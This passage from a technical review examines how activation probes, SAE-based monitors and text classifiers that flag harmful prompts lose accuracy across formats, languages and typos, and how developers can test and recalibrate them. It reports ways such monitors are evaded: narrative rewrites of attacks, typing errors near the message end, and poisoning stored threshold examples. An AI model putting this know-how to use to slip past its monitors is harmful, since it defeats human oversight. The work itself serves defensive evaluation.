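A third remedy was a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Finally, the researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. This lowered their weighted error by 0.008 on average, whereas a better design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025.

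Training on long prompts worked as well, but it made training 22 times more expensive.

Moving from short to long prompts adds text around the request but doesn't change the format of the request itself. Two of the study's other tests come closer to changing the format. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as narratives, and the sliding-window probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42.5%. Rewriting can remove the harm from a request, so the researchers kept only narratives that still led to a harmful reply.

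In the other test, which bears on prose and code, Kramár and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary harmless prompts unrelated to coding, then measured false alarms on harmless coding prompts. The sliding-window probe flagged only 0.7% of the coding prompts. The threshold worked for harmless requests about code, but the training data probably included similar requests, and they don't report a separate miss rate for attacks written as code.

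### Typing errors near the end of a message

A typing error is a small change of format, because it changes how a message is written but usually not what it means. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) of the security firm Zenity trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message. They added an average of 3.3 common errors to each test message, such as a wrong letter in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe's catch rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, although its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

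They report that a new threshold can't close the gap, so the change in format doesn't just shift all scores by the same amount. Malicious messages were more likely to fall below the threshold than harmless ones were to rise above it.

A typo turned the activation at the mistyped token by 43–56° on average, but less than 15% of that effect remained ten tokens later. A wrong letter ten tokens before the end of the prompt turned the activation at the probe's position by 4.7°. Replacing the final question mark with a slash turned it by 26.4°, about three-quarters of the typical angle between two different prompts.

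This suggests reading the activation a little later. David and colleagues added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after each message, retrained the probe on the last token of that text, and then discarded the text so that it would not affect the model's reply. The retrained probe caught 99.3% of correctly typed malicious messages and 98.7% of mistyped ones. Training the original probe on mistyped messages helped less, raising its catch rate on them from 85.4% to 93.8%. Probes that read every token of the message lost at most 0.5 points when messages were mistyped.

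Errors spread throughout a message are harder to handle. A probe that averaged over all the tokens lost 16.8 points when every second word had a wrong letter. The probe that read only the last token lost 6.9 points, and probes that could concentrate on certain tokens lost about 4.

A translation or a program differs from English prose at nearly every token, so the gains for a few typing errors may not carry over. But a fixed English text at the end would put the probe's reading position in the same format every time. That could reduce an offset between prose and code, though David and colleagues didn't test it. In their experiments, the fixed text raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5% on prompts from datasets left out of training.

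Those unfamiliar datasets caused much larger losses than the typing errors. Even without typing errors, leaving a dataset out of training lowered AUROC from 0.998 to 0.81–0.92, depending on the design of the probe. A test that changes only the format can't reveal this weakness.

### SAE-based monitors in several languages

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) is the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own product, a detector for an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The detector finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to the agent. It runs a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main one and uses the SAE features active on each token to classify it. Goodfire trained the detector on synthetic messages to protect users' privacy.

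On real messages, the SAE-based probe found more of the personal data than probes that read raw activations, and its performance dropped less from synthetic to real messages. The real messages varied more in layout and length, but they also contained a different mix of personal data, so the two sets differed in more than format. The synthetic training messages included both English and Japanese, so the result doesn't show whether a detector trained only on English works in Japanese.

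Goodfire also compared the probes by language, this time on synthetic messages. The SAE-based probe was better in Japanese but not in English. The Japanese comparison used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so language may not explain the difference.

A much smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task, did as well as the SAE-based probe at marking the exact extent of each item, and better when marking half of an item was enough. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings and that earlier studies mostly found no advantage for SAE-based probes. Reading activations showed its clearest benefit over asking the same Llama model directly. It raised F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found, from 51% to 96%.

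Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between languages directly in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They trained classifiers on the SAE features of Gemma 2 models to detect toxic text in five languages. In languages other than English, classifiers trained on English had F1 scores 15–20% lower than classifiers trained on the language itself. F1 depends on the classification threshold, so the drop could come from a change in the direction that separates toxic text from other text, a change in the best threshold, or both. The datasets may also differ in topic, or in what their annotators considered toxic.

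Gallifant and colleagues found that the full set of SAE features did better than raw activations, with F1 scores of 0.85–0.90 against 0.80–0.85. But their method gave the SAE features an advantage, because they summed those features over the whole text and read the raw activations only at the last token. The typing-error experiments show that where a probe reads can matter a great deal.

### How three kinds of monitor fail

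A probe on raw activations can use any information that lies along its direction, but it is vulnerable to offset, attenuation and rotation. It may also depend on a property that accompanies harm only in the training format, such as the wording of English threats. When it fails on a new format, it often just gives a low score, as it would for a harmless input. Its advantage is that developers can usually correct for a rotation by training it on examples in the new format.

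An SAE-based probe can also lose a feature's signal completely if attenuation pushes the feature below its cut-off, and it can't use any part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Lee and colleagues' results on images suggest another problem. If "weapon" has one feature in text and another in pictures, a probe trained only on text gives the picture feature no weight.

In return, an SAE-based probe can draw on many features, so one may still detect a concept when another misses it. Developers can also see which features the probe uses and remove those that indicate a language or script. Neither property guarantees the probe will work in a new format, and the Rakuten and toxicity studies don't show that SAE-based probes are generally better.

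An audit that searches for a named feature, such as "deception", depends on far fewer signals. Karne found that well-labelled features missed about one in three cases in Cyrillic Serbian. That result matters most for this kind of audit, because no classifier has learned to compensate for the misses. If an auditor checked five such features and their misses were independent, all five would miss the same case 0.4% of the time ($1/3^5$). But a format that weakens one feature may well weaken the others, so the true figure could be much closer to one in three.

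Misses are more serious in an audit than in monitoring. A monitor that misses one deceptive answer may catch the next, but an auditor who sees no deception features fire on a set of programs may conclude that the model isn't deceptive when it writes code. That conclusion is justified only if the same features fire on programs known to be deceptive.

There is little direct evidence on how much a monitor loses by using only a few features. Gallifant and colleagues compared the full set with the 10, 20 or 50 features that differed most between toxic and harmless texts. In one experiment, the small sets scored 0.75–0.80, below both alternatives. Elsewhere they report that the small sets scored higher on average than the full set and varied less, and that the full set did better only in its best results. They chose these features using labelled data, not by reading feature labels, so an audit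 that chooses features by their labels could do worse.

### Testing a monitor format by format

A developer can start by listing every format the system accepts, including those in uploaded files and tool outputs, and building a matched set of examples for each. A harmful example might be a request for a program that steals saved passwords. The developer would write the request in English, Serbian and Python comments, and also show it in a screenshot, then do the same with a similar but harmless request, such as one for a program that exports a user's own passwords. Software can convert text between writing systems and convert most data formats, but people need to check translations, diagrams and programs for changes in content.

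Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones matter in testing because easier examples can hide a probe's failure. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), a harmfulness probe trained on English had an AUROC of 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic when the harmless prompts were easy to recognise. With harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, these fell to 0.786 and 0.561, while French stayed at 0.993. The layer for each test was chosen for its performance in English, and the harder test used a later one, which may explain some of the fall. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

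Each format needs enough harmless cases to set a threshold. Gao gives a lower limit. Suppose that the threshold is the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases, and that the developer wants 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. If the true rate were higher than $\alpha$, the chance that none of the $m$ cases exceeded the threshold would be less than $(1-\alpha)^m$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

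$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)} .$$

This is 59 cases for a 5% false-alarm rate and 299 for 1%. Ten rewordings of one prompt don't count as ten cases, because they aren't independent. Testing 100 harmful cases per format would measure a 75% catch rate to within about 8 points, which is enough to notice a fall to 37% but not a fall of a few points.

#### Measuring false alarms and misses

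Next, the developer freezes the monitor and records false alarms and misses in each format at the threshold actually in use. If a format does badly, two further tests help to find the cause:

1. Set a new threshold for that format. If this restores the catch rate at the same false-alarm rate, the problem is an offset.
2. If it doesn't, train a new probe on examples in that format. If the new probe works, the direction has probably rotated, or the old probe depended on something that was missing from the new format.

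If the new probe also fails, the signal may be weak at the chosen layer or token, and a probe at another position may work better, as it did for mistyped messages. The model may also not have understood the input, in which case it may be unable to give a harmful answer in that format. Reading its replies would help to tell these explanations apart.

False-alarm rates should be measured per task as well as per message. An agent may read English, JSON and program code within one task, and every step gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. Gao calculates that if a monitor raises false alarms on 5% of steps, a harmless task of ten independent steps has a 40% chance of at least one.

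#### Training on several formats

The results so far support adding examples of the formats on which a monitor fails to its training data. In Mishra and colleagues' medical experiment, mixed training recovered about two-thirds of the performance lost to changes of style. David and colleagues recovered about 70% of the performance lost to typing errors, although the probe saw random combinations of errors in training and a fixed combination in the test. These are small changes of format, and the results don't show that mixing prose with programs or pictures would help as much.

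The developer should also leave each format out of training in turn and test on it. As with broad truth probes, success on the training formats is weak evidence that a monitor will work on a format nobody anticipated.

#### Setting a threshold for each format

When the problem is an offset, a handful of labelled examples can be enough to set a separate threshold, as Aziz and colleagues found. After a model update, Shire and Kim rescored stored harmless prompts and used the scores to set a new threshold, which brought false alarms to 0.98–1.02 times the target in one group of tests. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends setting a threshold for each language and never on pooled data, based on tests of a text classifier that passes uncertain cases to people.

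However, a monitor with the same false-alarm rate in two formats can still catch far fewer harmful requests in one of them. In the example at the start of this section, the false-alarm rate is 1% in both the unchanged format and the one that halves the harmful scores, but the monitor catches 75% of harmful requests in the first and 20% in the second. Developers would have to decide whether to accept more false alarms in the second format, use another monitor for it or stop accepting it.

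Separate thresholds also require the system to recognise the format. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* notes that language identification is less reliable for low-resource languages. The system also needs a rule for messages that mix formats. It could score each part separately, but that again gives a single message several chances to trigger a false alarm.

Attackers can exploit the examples used to set a monitor's threshold. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 stored harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the threshold rose so high that the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Developers should therefore check any examples they take from live traffic.

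#### Adding a text-based check

A classifier that reads the text doesn't depend on the monitored model's activations, so it may fail on different inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% of the attacks rewritten as narratives, while the sliding-window probe missed 42.5%. But Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher.

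Text-based detectors need the same tests in each format. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a detector that compares prompts with a stored collection of English attacks. Its detection rate depended much more on the kind of attack than on the language. With false alarms at no more than 1%, it caught 78.5–91.9% of attacks in one test set, depending on the language, but only 3.3–6.4% in another.

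Another option is to translate inputs into English before classifying them, but the evidence for this is mixed. Translation reduced the gap that Yao and colleagues found at the 0.9 threshold to 0.8–1.4 points. In the toxicity study, however, translation did no better than training on the original language, and English-trained classifiers did better on untranslated text in related languages.

The order of the two checks also affects what they can catch. In a cascade, the text classifier checks only what the probe passes on, so even a perfect classifier can't catch harmful requests that the probe misses. Suppose the probe from the opening example either flags or passes on every request that scores above 1.28, which includes about 10% of harmless English requests. It would then catch or pass on 96% of harmful English requests, but only 76% of harmful ones in the format that lowers every score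 by 1, and 59% in the format that halves the average harmful score.

To find such misses, operators can send the text classifier a random sample of low-scoring inputs in every format. Comparing its decisions with the probe's would show where the probe is failing on real traffic, including in formats the original test left out. The matched sets remain useful after deployment because a model update can move the scores again, by a different amount in each format.
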